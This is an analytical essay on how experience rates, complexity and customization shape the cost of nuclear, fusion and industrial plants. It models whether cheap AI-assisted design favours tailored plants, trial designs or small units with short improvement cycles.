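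A mix of reactor models may slow construction by increasing the regulator's workload and straining supply chains. If so, cheap design could slow nuclear construction, because utilities that could afford a new design for every site would give regulators more designs to review and suppliers more kinds of parts to make.

### Complexity, customization and the case of fusion

An experience rate of 8% is low compared with the 23% that Sweerts and colleagues list for solar panels. Malhotra and Schmidt attribute such differences to complexity and customization. In his interview with Roberts, Schmidt suggested judging complexity by whether replacing one component forces engineers to change many others, and whether they know how. A phone still works with a larger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart unless engineers change other parts too.

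Malhotra and Schmidt sort technologies by three levels of complexity (simple, design-intensive and complex) and three levels of customization. Solar modules are simple, cars and wind turbines are design-intensive, and nuclear plants are complex. Learning should be fastest for simple, standardized technologies. Current nuclear plants are at the opposite extreme, both complex and customized.

A simple product can have a complicated production process, which gives its makers more to improve. Schmidt said solar modules require hundreds of manufacturing steps and most of the innovation happened in the factory. Manufacturers learned, for example, to slice silicon into thinner wafers and waste less of it. They could test such changes on a running production line, whereas an improvement to a large plant has to wait until someone builds the next one.

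The grid is based on a review of 12 technologies, and *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* calls for more systematic and replicable ways to place technologies on it. Schmidt thinks the grid can distinguish a likely experience rate of 10% to 12% from one of 20% to 25%, but not 12% from 15%.

Tang et al. (*Nature Energy*, 2026) applied this approach to fusion power. They linked the experience rates of other technologies to unit size, complexity and customization, then rated magnetic and laser fusion on the same scales. Fusion plants would be large and extremely complex, and would need a moderate amount of customization. Technologies with these characteristics have experience rates of 2% to 8%, whereas existing cost projections for fusion are based on rates of 8% to 20%.

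Differences in the experience rate lead to large differences in cost over many plants. At a rate of 8%, the hundredth plant costs 57% as much as the first. It costs 87% as much at 2%, and about 23% as much at the 20% rate used in the earlier example. These rates are extrapolations from other technologies, not measurements of fusion plants, and they come from a period when people did nearly all the engineering.

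### Could AI speed up learning in complex plants?

AI might raise the experience rates of complex plants by doing some of the work that slows their improvement. According to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020), engineers find highly complex technologies extremely difficult to simulate or test in a laboratory, so they refine them slowly with data from real plants. Better simulation would address this problem. AI agents could also work out the consequences of a change, such as the new loads on a turbine's tower when its blades get longer.

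But a simulation needs accurate data on how materials and equipment behave, and for a new kind of plant some of that data has to come from operation. Malhotra cited nuclear plants as a technology whose problems engineers often discover only after building it. Those discoveries have to wait for construction, which took an average of 7.4 years for reactors in the six-country dataset. If a redesign took two years, doing it instantly would shorten the wait for the next plant's results from 9.4 years to 7.4, or by about a fifth.

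The reactor data do not clearly show whether experience mainly improved design or construction. Architect-engineers gained no significant savings from other firms' experience with the same reactor model. This suggests that much of the useful knowledge was in each firm's management and working methods, not in the shared reactor design. However, American architect-engineers often designed the rest of the plant themselves, so some of the knowledge may have been in those designs. AI could help firms reuse that knowledge, but it could not give a new crew practice in building the plant.

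With cheap design, complexity would probably still slow learning, but by less. Engineers could correct known problems faster and find more problems in advance, but they would still have to learn the rest from building and operating plants.

AI may do more to reduce the cost of customization. Knowledge from one site may not apply at the next, as when a biomass plant has to burn a different fuel. Malhotra and Schmidt recommend shared databases of fuel properties and geological conditions. AI could use such data to adapt a design to a new site at little cost, but builders would still have to make and install the parts that differ.

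### Why standard designs do not guarantee savings

The savings from copying also depend on whether builders can repeat the physical work, which American construction has struggled to do. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, cites an estimate that value added per hour of work in construction grew by a factor of only 1.1 between 1947 and 2010, compared with 8.6 in manufacturing. Builders needed about 85 hours of labor for 100 square feet of housing in 1962 and need about 86.5 today. These figures understate progress because modern houses have more bathrooms and stronger protection against wind and earthquakes, but most other measures also show little or no improvement.

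Potter, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, doubts that buyers' desire for unique homes is the main obstacle. Builders have to deal with different slopes, soils, climates and utility connections, and with about 20,000 American permitting jurisdictions. They also work at a smaller scale than most manufacturers. Americans buy about 15 million cars a year, but builders complete about 1 million single-family houses.

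Moving the work into a factory adds costs. The manufacturer has to divide the building into pieces that fit on a truck, strengthen them for the journey, and pay for transport. Crews then connect the pieces on site. High transport costs usually limit a factory's market to places within about a day's drive, which makes it harder to spread the cost of tooling over many buildings. Makers of mobile homes therefore run dozens of factories around the country instead of a few very large ones.

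Katerra, a California company founded in 2015, tried to overcome these problems with standard building components, its own factories and control over much of the construction process. It raised about $2 billion, much of it from the Japanese investor SoftBank, and filed for bankruptcy in 2021. Katerra had also expanded quickly and run into financing trouble, so its failure does not prove the approach cannot work. But Potter notes that many other American attempts at efficient factory construction have failed too.

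Cheap design could remove some of the obstacles that Potter describes. Builders often work from sparse drawings and fill in the gaps from shared habits, so a new construction method requires extra design work and training. It also carries a greater risk of going over budget. AI could produce complete drawings and adapt a standard building to each local code. It would do less to reduce the cost of transport or of materials such as lumber, drywall and concrete. Materials make up roughly half the cost of building a single-family house, and efficient, high-volume factories already produce them.

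These limits help explain why copying works so well for solar panels. Panels need no redesign for each site and are small enough to ship around the world, so one factory can serve many countries. A standardized building or chemical plant gains less if the factory can serve only nearby customers, or if crews must do a lot of site-specific work.

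## When does cheaper design make tailored plants worth building?

A standard plant rarely suits its site perfectly. A chemical plant beside a cold river, for instance, could use smaller coolers than a standard design that has to work in any climate. The *tailoring gain* is the cost saved or value added when engineers fit a design to its site or use. A tailored plant is worth building when this gain exceeds what the buyer would save by copying a standard design. Cheaper design lowers that threshold, and a simple model can estimate by how much.

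### A model of variety

Suppose an industry needs N plants and divides them equally among v designs. If v is 1, every plant is a copy. If v equals N, every plant is bespoke. Each design costs F in engineering and T in tooling and approval. The first plant costs a to build, and later ones become cheaper according to Wright's law. The average cost of a plant is then

cost per plant = (F + T) × v/N + a × A(v)

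where A(v) is the average construction cost as a fraction of the first plant's. Using v designs instead of one pays if

tailoring gain per plant > (F + T) × (v − 1)/N + a × [A(v) − A(1)]

The first term on the right is the cost of the additional designs, including their tooling and approvals. The second is the learning that builders lose by dividing their experience among designs. Cheap design reduces only F.

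The size of the second term depends on how much of what builders learn from one design applies to the next. If none of it does, the first plant of every design costs the full a. The second term disappears if all of it does, because costs then fall just as fast with many designs as with one.

Suppose there are 100 plants, with a first-plant cost of $100 million and an experience rate of 10%. Each design costs $50 million, plus $20 million for tooling and approval. If all 100 share one design, the hundredth plant costs about $50 million to build, and the average is $58.1 million. Design, tooling and approval add $0.7 million per plant, bringing the average total to $58.8 million per plant.

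If every plant has its own design and no learning carries over, each costs $170 million, which is $111 million more than a copy. If design were free, the gap would fall to $62 million. If learning carries over fully, the gap is $69 million at the original design cost and $20 million with free design. The table includes two cases in which several plants share each design.

| Number of designs for 100 plants | Extra cost per plant, no carry-over | The same with free design | Extra cost per plant, full carry-over | The same with free design |
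|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6.8 million | $6.3 million | $0.7 million | $0.2 million |
| 10 | $28.1 million | $23.6 million | $6.3 million | $1.8 million |
| 100 | $111.2 million | $61.7 million | $69.3 million | $19.8 million |

With 100 designs, free design and full carry-over narrow the gap by similar amounts, about $50 million and about $42 million. With ten designs, carry-over is worth $21.8 million per plant, while free design is worth only $4.5 million because ten plants already share the cost of each design.

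The assumed design cost is also high, at 29% of the cost of a tailored plant, about twice the top of Modon's range for large industrial projects. If a design costs $10 million instead, its share is about 8%, and the gap with 100 designs and no carry-over is $72 million. Free design would narrow that gap by only $10 million.

Even with free design and full carry-over, a unique design for every plant has to bring a gain of $20 million, about a third of the cost of a copy, to cover tooling and approval. If those costs fell to $2 million per design, a gain of about $2 million would be enough. Regulators and toolmakers could therefore have more influence than engineers on how varied plants become.

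The gain from tailoring is also smaller than the total improvement AI finds in a design. Unlimited Industries' automated search for a cheaper configuration, for example, could presumably have improved a standard plant too. Only the site-specific part of the saving favors tailoring.

Cheap design may lead to a larger family of standard designs before it leads to a unique design for every plant. Suppose a perfect fit is worth G per plant, and v designs capture G × (1 − 1/v) of it. Two designs then capture half of the possible gain and ten capture 90%. If learning carries over fully, the number of designs that gives the lowest net cost is

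v* = √(G × N / (F + T))

If G is $20 million, the best number of designs is about five at the original design cost and ten if design is free. Because the best number varies with the inverse square root of the total cost of a design, including its tooling and approval, that cost has to fall by three quarters before the number doubles.

Tailoring also makes more sense when the experience rate is low or the market is small. If no learning carries over between designs, builders of 100 unique plants lose $42 million per plant in savings from learning at a 10% experience rate and $67 million at 20%, but only $10 million to $35 million at the 2% to 8% that Tang and colleagues estimated for fusion. If buyers will only ever need two plants, separate designs cost $40 million more per plant than copies, or $15 million more if design is free.

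The model also assumes that builders finish each plant before starting the next. If they started all 100 at once, no plant could benefit from experience with the others, and copies would lose their learning advantage.

### How much learning carries over

Some of the best evidence on carry-over comes from aircraft, because manufacturers often build several versions of a plane in the same factory. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied the labor Lockheed used to build 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took about a sixth as many hours as the first, but later planes took more. Part of the increase came after Lockheed introduced the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment.

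Benkard adapted Wright's law to allow for partial carry-over. Leaving out the loss of experience over time, the formula is

experience with a version = planes of that version built + θ × planes of the other version built

where θ is the share of experience that carries over. The estimate of θ was about 0.7, which Benkard interprets as an overlap of about 70% in production tasks. This was the least stable of the model's estimates. Benkard also treats it as an upper limit for carry-over between different aircraft programs, because the two versions were so similar.

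Tailored plants can keep much of the savings from learning even when little experience carries over between them. If each of the 100 tailored plants benefits from 70% of the experience with earlier ones, the average construction cost is $61 million, $3 million more than for copies. At a carry-over of 10%, the average is $78 million, and builders keep about half of the savings. At that rate, the last of the 100 plants costs about as much as the eleventh copy of a single design.

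Benkard also found that only about 61% of Lockheed's experience at the start of a year remained at the end, partly because workers left or changed jobs. At that rate, a builder who finishes one plant a month can never accumulate more than 25 plants' worth of experience. In the worked example, the cost of a copy would level off at about $61 million instead of falling to $50 million by the hundredth plant, so a long run of copies would be less valuable. Robots that kept their skills could restore some of that value.

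Military aircraft have a more direct trade-off between design cost and learning. The F-35 fighter's three versions are based on one airframe, which was intended to save development costs. Bongers (2017), in *Learning and Forgetting in the Jet Fighter Aircraft Industry*, estimated an experience rate of about 9% for the F-35A, compared with about 14% for the F-22A and the F/A-18E/F. At those rates, the hundredth F-35A costs 53% as much as the first, compared with 37% for the other two aircraft. Bongers suggests that building the versions together slowed learning, and concludes that the net effect on the price of an aircraft is indeterminate. The comparison covers only three types of aircraft, so other differences between the programs could also explain the F-35A's lower rate.

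If AI had designed the F-35, three separate airframes might have cost little more to develop than one. Sharing an airframe would then have lost much of its original purpose, but separate airframes would probably have further reduced the carry-over in production between versions. Cheap design therefore removes the development reason for sharing parts between versions, but not the production reason.

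Evidence from other factories suggests that the effect of variety on productivity depends on the kind of variety. *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) found that one manufacturer became more productive when it made several generations of its main product family at the same time. Knowledge passed from older generations to newer ones, but not significantly between that family and the firm's other products. Extensive customization for individual buyers, which is the kind of variety most relevant to tailored plants, lowered productivity.

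Studies of chipmaking differ on how much learning carries over from one product generation to the next. Irwin and Klenow (1994) found only weak carry-over between generations of memory chips, marginally significant in two of seven. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found pervasive carry-over between generations of EPROMs, an erasable type of memory chip. More recent estimates by Goldberg and Juhász point to learning on individual products, along with savings when one firm makes several products.

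Reactors are closer to the plants in the model, and the evidence on them is less encouraging. In Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's data, experience with other reactor models did not significantly lower cost and was associated with longer construction times. But experience with other models grew over time, so this result may partly reflect other changes over the period that their controls missed.

The evidence suggests that much of builders' experience carries over between close variants, but little carries over between plants that share only a general type. An AI system could use cheap design labor to keep variants close, for example by changing the coolers to suit a site while leaving the foundations, pipe routes and order of construction alone. This would give up some of the benefit of tailoring so that builders could still use their experience.

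### Design cost per kilowatt

The model treats all plants as the same size, but design adds more to the cost per megawatt of a small plant. Engineers have to specify a pump and check its connections whatever its size, so design costs probably rise more slowly than capacity. Suppose design costs $30 million for a 50-megawatt plant and $150 million for a 1,000-megawatt plant. The large plant has 20 times the capacity but only five times the design cost.

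| Plant | Design cost per kW | Saving per kW if design costs 80% less |
|---|---|---|
| One-off, 50 MW | $600 | $480 |
| One-off, 1,000 MW | $150 | $120 |
| One of 20 copies, 50 MW each | $30 | $24 |

Under these illustrative assumptions, cheap design helps small tailored plants more than it helps large one-off plants or copies of a small unit. Before the saving, a small tailored plant has to gain $570 per kilowatt from tailoring to make up for the design cost that copies avoid, and the saving lowers that to $114.

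The comparison depends on how fast design costs grow with plant size. If the large plant's design cost $600 million, both one-off plants would have the same overhead per kilowatt. As a rough check, the accounts for the well-run American reactor of 1987 put its design and management team at $284 per kilowatt in 1987 dollars, although not all of that was for design. Design overheads for complex plants may therefore be higher than the $150 per kilowatt in the table, but still well below $600.

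Approval can be an even greater burden for a small plant. The $98 million in American regulatory fees for a single reactor of a new design comes to $98 per kilowatt at 1,000 megawatts and $1,960 at 50 megawatts. A regulator might charge less to review a small, simple reactor, but the fee would have to fall by 95% to match the large plant's cost per kilowatt. Small tailored plants are therefore more likely to benefit from cheap design in industries where approval is simple.

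Small tailored plants would also have to compete with large plants, which usually cost less per kilowatt to build. A buyer who needs 1,000 megawatts at one site might still choose a large plant. The saving on design matters most to buyers who need only 50 megawatts, or who have a site where a standard unit works badly.

### Trying several designs before choosing one

Buyers can also try several designs for a time to find out which one to copy. *Standardization, diversity and learning* (David and Rothwell, 1996) analyzes the trade-off a country faces between building several types of nuclear reactor, to discover which works best, and repeating one type, to learn to build and run it more cheaply.

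In *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*, Rothwell (2001) applied this framework to China, which was buying reactors from four vendors based in China, France, Canada and Russia. Financing constraints partly explained the variety. Rothwell argued that it could still be optimal experimentation if it was the first stage of a longer program that later settled on one design. China would need an organized effort to learn from the differences, and might have to operate the plants before choosing a standard.

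The variety model gives a rough estimate of how cheap design would affect such a trial. Suppose an industry builds one plant from each of five designs and then copies the best for the remaining 95. With no carry-over, the trial adds about $480 million to the program's cost. Of that, $280 million pays for the four extra designs, including tooling and approval, and the other $200 million comes from lost learning. To break even, the winning design would have to save about $5 million per plant compared with the one the industry would otherwise have copied, or $3 million if design were free.

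Both figures are small next to the $111 million and $62 million that a unique design for every plant would have to gain. Cheap design therefore makes a stronger case for experimenting before standardizing than for tailoring every plant. The case for experimenting is weaker if the industry will build only a few more plants, since fewer copies would benefit from the better design, or if the trial delays the other 95. AI could shorten the design work and the analysis of results, but some faults appear only after years of operation.

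China slowly concentrated on fewer designs. According to Rothwell (2024), in *Can the European nuclear power industry compete with the Chinese nuclear power industry?*, the country had 57 reactors of 13 types in operation by mid-2024. Two types made up 20 of the 29 reactors under construction. An earlier design, the CPR1000, was supposed to become the standard, and China built 18 of them. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, a review recommended an upgraded version instead.

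In China, export rights mattered as well as cost and performance. French and American companies owned some of the rights to the CPR1000, which limited exports, while the Chinese developer of the newer HPR1000 says it can export that reactor without foreign permission. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) find that China has kept its reactor costs under control, whereas American costs rose partly because reactors were not standardized. Their finding is consistent with David and Rothwell's framework, but it does not show that the early variety of reactors helped China choose a better one.

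Cowan and Foray (1995), in *The Changing Economics of Technological Learning*, anticipated part of the argument about AI. They distinguished the same two kinds of learning and observed that industries often narrow their options early. Experts at a 1955 conference in Geneva discussed about 100 types of reactor, and three years later about 12 remained. A rejected design may have useful features that nobody goes on to explore.

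Cowan and Foray expected computer simulation to make variety cheaper in two ways. Engineers could test many more designs before building any, much as carmakers were starting to simulate crashes instead of crashing real cars. They could also preserve a rejected design as a working simulation, which costs less than keeping a plant running and is easier to restart. An industry could then explore more options before choosing a standard, or maintain two or three competing standards and keep learning from each.

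Cowan and Foray measured the delay before standardization by the number of experiments rather than by years. AI could let engineers compare 10,000 simulated designs in the time they once needed for ten, so an industry might explore much more widely and still choose a standard sooner. The variety would exist mostly on computers, and the plants could all be copies of the winning design. Their argument therefore supports using cheaper design to explore more options, but it supports building tailored plants only where the simulations find large differences between the best designs for different sites.

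The argument assumes that the simulations are accurate. Cowan and Foray stressed that engineers would still need real experiments to check them. Foray and Conesa (1995), in *Discovery in the Context of Application*, describe a case where such experiments were difficult, the American program to develop an aircraft that could take off from a runway and reach orbit. No ground facility could reproduce flight above Mach 8 (eight times the speed of sound), and hypersonic wind-tunnel tests generally lasted a few seconds at most. Simulations had to use large approximations, partly because no known law could predict turbulence. Results from below Mach 5 did not hold at higher speeds, so experience with earlier engines was of limited help.

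Foray and Conesa also write that separate research teams can explore more designs, but each may lack the test equipment and measurements they all need. The American program had its contractors work together on a single design, which made it easier to share equipment and measurements but increased the risk of missing a better aircraft. AI makes it cheaper for separate teams to produce designs, but they would still benefit from sharing test facilities and data.

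For a familiar type of chemical plant, engineers can check a simulation against many running plants, so AI could probably compare designs well without building a trial series. Fusion plants have much less operating data. An industry could still use simulation to choose which five designs to build. Cowan and Foray suggest preserving the options that differ most, because dropping one of two similar designs loses little. The industry would then have to run the plants to find out which predictions were right. Sensors on commercial plants could provide much of that information at low cost, since the owner would be paying for the plant anyway.

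## Does cheap design speed up improvement more for small units?

An *improvement cycle* begins with a design and ends when engineers have learned enough from running the finished plant or unit to design a better version. Cheap design shortens only the design stage, so its effect depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes.

### The steps of an improvement cycle

Engineers design a version, a factory or construction crew builds it, engineers test it, and operators run it until they know what should change. If design becomes instant and everything else takes as long as before, the number of cycles in a given period rises by a factor of

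speedup = T / (T − D)

where T is the length of the original cycle and D is the part spent on design.

Suppose a small unit, such as a pump, takes 6 months to design, 1 to build and 1 to test, and its makers learn all they need from the test. Instant design shortens the cycle from 8 months to 2, so the makers can complete four times as many cycles in the same period. A large plant might take 3 years to design and 6 to build, and then have to run for 1 year before its makers learn what they need. Instant design shortens that cycle from 10 years to 7, which allows only about 1.4 times as many cycles.

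Six years is an ambitious build time for a large reactor. France's EDF is aiming to build its next model, the EPR2, in 70 months (Davies, 2026, *EDF Aiming For 70-Month Construction Target For New EPR2 Nuclear Plants*). EDF's most recent reactor, Flamanville 3, took 17 years from the start of construction to operation.

Cheap design saves far more calendar time on the large plant. Engineers would finish four cycles of the small unit in 8 months instead of 32, and four cycles of the large plant in 28 years instead of 40. A government that wants a mature reactor design by a certain date might care more about the 12 years saved than about the number of cycles per decade.

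But the number of cycles determines how quickly one technology can pull ahead of another. If each cycle lowers the small unit's cost by 2%, the 15 cycles that now fit into a decade lower it by 26%, and the 60 that would fit with instant design would lower it by 70%. To keep up, the large plant's cost has to fall by 26% per cycle at the current pace and by 57% per cycle once design is instant. This comparison probably favors the small unit too much, because shorter cycles leave less time to discover wear or receive customer complaints, so each cycle might lower the cost by less than 2%.

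Size matters here only because large plants usually take longer to build. The table also includes a small unit that needs a long durability test and a large plant that is quick to build.

| Product | Design | Build | Test or operation | Full cycle | With instant design | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small unit | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month | 8 months | 2 months | 4.0 |
| Small unit with a long durability test | 6 months | 1 month | 24 months | 31 months | 25 months | 1.2 |
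| Large plant | 3 years | 6 years | 1 year | 10 years | 7 years | 1.4 |
| Large plant, built quickly | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year | 6 years | 3 years | 2.0 |

The small unit's fourfold speedup also requires nearly all the design time to disappear. If a month of checking and approval remains, the speedup falls to 2.7. An extra month has almost no effect on the large plant's speedup.

In practice, builders of large plants may start a new one every year without waiting for the previous cycle to end, but each plant uses lessons from plants begun many years earlier. A growing industry therefore builds many plants before it knows what is wrong with the first. If construction starts double every three years, they grow tenfold over a 10-year cycle and fivefold over a 7-year one. Instant design, by cutting the cycle from 10 years to 7, would roughly halve the number of plants being started each year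 when the industry can first correct the design. The small unit has much less to gain, since at the same growth rate its output would rise by only 17% during an 8-month cycle.

### Learning time, generation time and build time

Lopes Cardozo and Ward (2024) analyze the conflict between learning and rapid growth in *The interplay of the innovation cycle, build time, lifetime, and deployment rate*, published in Oxford Open Energy. Their main case is fusion power. They treat a technology as a series of generations and compare three periods:

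- The *learning time* is how long engineers need, after one generation appears, to develop ideas for a better one, make a prototype and evaluate it.
- The *generation time* is the interval between one generation and the next.
- The build time is how long a new unit takes to construct.

When learning takes up the whole interval between generations, the learning rate limits innovation, and faster engineering brings the next generation sooner. If engineers have learned all they can well before the next generation appears, the time between generations is the limit, and faster engineering adds little unless the maker also releases new generations more often.

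A small product does not necessarily benefit from faster design. Lopes Cardozo and Ward put the innovation cycle for smartphones at four to six weeks, but new generations appear every year or two, about as often as people replace their phones. Phone makers could use cheap design to make each generation better, but they would have little reason to launch one every month. Solar manufacturers can make better use of faster design because they can try out changes on a running production line.

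For large plants, the generation time can't be shorter than the build time. Engineers have to finalize the design before construction starts, so what they learn during construction can only improve a later plant. They also need to run the finished plant, which Lopes Cardozo and Ward expect to take at least a few years. By their estimate, the single year of operation in the example above is optimistic. With three years of operation, instant design would speed up the cycle by a third.

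Nuclear fission has had only three generations of reactors in 70 years. Build time cannot fully explain this, since seven 10-year cycles would have fit into that period. The industry also lost most of its orders after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and stricter rules made new designs harder to approve.

In *Economic aspects of the deployment of fusion energy* (2019), Lopes Cardozo concluded that the cost and long construction time of fusion plants rule out an effective innovation cycle. To remedy this, the 2024 paper proposes shorter build times and parallel trials of several concepts. Cheap design could help shorten build times if engineers used it to find plant designs that crews can assemble faster. Taking a year off construction shortens the cycle as much as taking a year off design, and the large plant in the example has twice as many years of construction to shorten.

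Developers can also learn from smaller machines. *A value-led vision for fusion energy*, an Eindhoven University of Technology article in Innovation News Network, recommends compact fusion reactors that sell heat to industry. These would be quicker to build than a full power plant and might find paying customers earlier. Their results would help designers of a large plant only as far as the physics and materials behave the same way at both sizes.

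Jewell (2024), in *Commentary on ‘the interplay of the innovation cycle, build time, lifetime’*, welcomes the attention to generations but points out that Lopes Cardozo and Ward only illustrate their account, which researchers still need to test on data. She also asks what counts as a generation. Phones and reactors have numbered generations, whereas wind turbines have improved through gradual increases in size and better siting.

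Her question also applies to the cycle calculation. Sixty revisions of a pump may improve it less than one new generation improves a reactor. The number of cycles measures how many chances engineers get to learn, but nobody has established how much they learn from each one across different technologies.

### Trying several concepts at once

Builders who cannot shorten the cycle can try more designs in each one. Lopes Cardozo and Ward estimate how many fusion concepts are worth testing at the same time. If each has a probability p of success and the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one of N concepts works is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The net value of the trials is then

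net value = k × [1 − (1 − p)^N] − N

where k is the expected value of a working concept, measured in units of the cost of one trial.

For k = 30 and p = 0.3, a single trial has a net value of 8. The best number of trials is 7, with a net value of 20.5, although anything from 5 to 8 does nearly as well. Under other plausible assumptions, the best number ranges from 5 to 15. Lopes Cardozo and Ward conclude that governments and investors should support many concepts instead of trying to pick a winner.

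Cheap design hardly changes this result if most of a trial's cost is construction. If design makes up a fifth of the cost, making it free raises k from 30 to 37.5, but the best number of trials is still seven. Better selection has a larger effect. If simulation raised the chance of success to 0.5 by screening out weak concepts, the best number of trials would fall to four and their net value would rise to 24.1.

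The formula assumes that concepts succeed or fail independently. Lopes Cardozo and Ward acknowledge that this is not quite true, since all fusion concepts have to overcome some of the same obstacles. They argue that the approaches still differ enough to make parallel trials worthwhile. Some designs, for instance, have no solid inner wall for neutrons to damage.

A successful trial also does not guarantee that the plant will become cheap. Tang and colleagues expect the dominant fusion designs, magnetic and laser, to remain uncompetitive because of their low experience rates. They advise governments not to fund fusion as a core part of future energy systems unless developers produce designs with different characteristics. Seven trials of large, complicated machines could identify a working design that still improves slowly. The case for parallel trials is stronger if they include concepts with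 smaller or simpler units.

A recent American program combined parallel trials with short build times. In August 2025 the US Department of Energy selected 11 advanced reactor projects and aimed for at least three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. Four reactors met the deadline and a fifth followed by early August, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). One of them, Oklo's Groves reactor in Texas, went from an empty site to criticality in less than a year.

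These reactors show that a cycle for a small nuclear unit can take months instead of a decade, but not that cheap design was the reason. The companies used a special approval route through the Department of Energy, and the reactors were small test machines. Antares's Mark-0 was the first to reach criticality, in early June, and the company is already moving on to a version that generates electricity. Patel (2026), in *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*, reported in October that the department was reviewing the new design. Less than five months passed between the two events, so experience from running Mark-0 can have had only a limited influence on the new design.

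### Can simulation replace building?

The main objection to the cycle calculation is that engineers may not need to build each version. If they can learn from a simulation what they would have learned from a year of operation, they can improve a large plant's design many times before construction starts. A simulated cycle that takes a week would replace 2 months of building and testing for the small unit and 7 years of building and operation for the large plant. Large plants would then gain the most from AI, and small units would lose their speed advantage.

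The strength of this objection depends on what share of the lessons a simulation can supply. That share is already high for some kinds of design work. Engineers have long calculated how air flows around a wing or how a frame bends under load. They now also train AI models, called surrogates, to approximate such calculations with far less computation. *Fluid Intelligence* (2025) identifies surrogates as the use of AI that could save the most time and money in simulating fluids. *PhysicsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models in engineering design, describes the purpose of surrogates as assessing the thousands of candidate shapes a designer might want to compare.

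The time savings can be large. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a computer model that runs alongside a research reactor at Purdue University. One kind of detailed simulation of the reactor typically takes 8.6 hours on a computing cluster, so a thousand runs in sequence would take almost a year. The developers ran simulations under many operating conditions in advance and used the results to build faster approximations.

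A surrogate's accuracy depends on the simulations used to train it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a surrogate can be accurate within the range of its training examples and fail outside it, and recommends that an AI system recognize such cases and return to the full simulation. That works when the full simulation is reliable, which is hard to establish for a new type of plant. *CTF4Nuclear* (2026), a set of shared tests for models of fission and fusion reactors, notes that data from operating reactors are scarce and proprietary, and that no full-scale demonstrators exist for the newest class of fission designs. Researchers therefore mostly use detailed simulations as their reference, so a surrogate could match the reference perfectly and still mispredict how the reactor behaves.

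Aging is hard to simulate because it depends on small differences in welds, water chemistry and stress over many years. The cracked pipes at Civaux, for example, were discovered only after about two decades of operation. Corrosion still disrupts French reactors. *EDF Extends Reactor Outage Until January After Corrosion Signs* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that EDF extended a shutdown at Gravelines 5 by seven weeks. AI could use records from old plants to predict where corrosion will appear in similar ones, but a plant with new materials or temperatures has no such records.

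Material defects are a different problem, because a design simulation normally assumes that the steel meets its specification and so cannot show that a supplier delivered something worse. Flamanville 3 needs a new reactor vessel lid only two years after it first reached criticality. *The shocking story of the Flamanville 3 lid* (Laponche and Labrousse, 2026) traces the problem to the forge that made the original, and says the French regulator warned EDF about serious quality problems there as early as 2005. The article is openly critical of EDF, but the replacement is not in dispute, and EDF planned to carry it out during a 350-day shutdown. Inspectors have to physically find and measure such a defect before simulation can help estimate how dangerous it is.

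A plant's first operation tests everything together, including the control software, the operators' procedures and thousands of parts from different suppliers. EDF has stopped Flamanville 3 several times since it entered service, including for checks in July 2026 (Boursorama, *Nucléaire français : l'EPR de Flamanville mis à l'arrêt pour "contrôles"*, 2026). Some of these stops may have been routine, and better simulation might have prevented others. Still, the design needed a long period of adjustment even though engineers had analyzed it for two decades.

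Even the quick American test reactors left most of these questions unanswered. The US Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Celebrates Fourth Criticality Ahead of July 4th Goal* (2026) describes the test of Aalo Atomics' design as a zero-power demonstration. Such a test can confirm calculations of how neutrons behave in the core, but it produces almost no heat, so it provides little evidence of how the fuel, pumps and pipes will hold up at full power.

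Research published in 2026 mostly treats simulation and experiment as complementary. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) lists experimental validation among the ways to close the gap between simulated training data and real machines. *Gradient-based optimization of nuclear criticality experiments using neural surrogate eigenvalue sensitivities* (2026) uses AI to design better physical experiments, which it describes as still central to validating new reactors and fuels. It also describes test facilities, run by Argonne National Laboratory from 1955 to 1990, that made experiments quicker. Their interchangeable tubes, arranged in a grid, let researchers try many arrangements of materials without building a new assembly each time.

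Simulation therefore weakens the argument for small units but doesn't overturn it. Builders of large plants can use it to remove many faults in advance, but the rest still take years to appear. Makers of small units can use simulation too, and they can check and correct it against real products more often. They could do this 60 times in a decade with a 2-month cycle, compared with once or twice for a large plant with a 7-year cycle.

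### Does AI learn more from each trial?

AI might also draw more lessons from each version that people build. In a discussion under a post on the industrial explosion by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, one commenter suggested that superintelligent AI would need fewer doublings of production to halve a product's cost. The reply was that better learning gives a one-time gain. In Wright's law, if AI learns m times as much from each unit, n units provide as much experience as m × n did before:

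c(n) = a × (m × n)^(−b) = m^(−b) × a × n^(−b)

Cost is lower by the fixed factor m^(−b), but it still falls by the same percentage as before with each further doubling. This one-time reduction is larger for technologies whose costs already fall quickly with each doubling.

| Experience rate | Cost reduction if AI learns 2.3 times as much | Cost reduction if AI learns 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|
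| 20% | 24% | 52% |
| 8% | 10% | 24% |

The gain takes time because AI can learn more only from new units, except where good records of old ones exist. Suppose a manufacturer with a 20% experience rate has made 100 units when AI starts to learn 10 times as much from each. The next 100 units add as much experience as 1,000 would have before, and cost falls by 54%. The next two doublings of cumulative output lower it by 28% and 23%, after which the rate settles back toward 20%. A maker of small units might go through these three doublings in a few years, but a reactor industry that had built 100 plants would have to build 700 more.

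The commenter was not persuaded that the slope would stay the same, because modern engineers can build a rope bridge that holds on the first attempt, whereas people without physics or precise measurements might have needed a thousand failures. The reply pointed out that a permanently steeper curve implies an ever-growing advantage. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of units built for people and 30% for AI, people would need about 60 times as many units to match AI's cost at the thousandth unit, and about 3,900 times as many at the millionth. The reply accepted that people might reach a limit and that AI could continue past it. Both sides argued from intuition and examples, since no production data from superintelligent AI exist.

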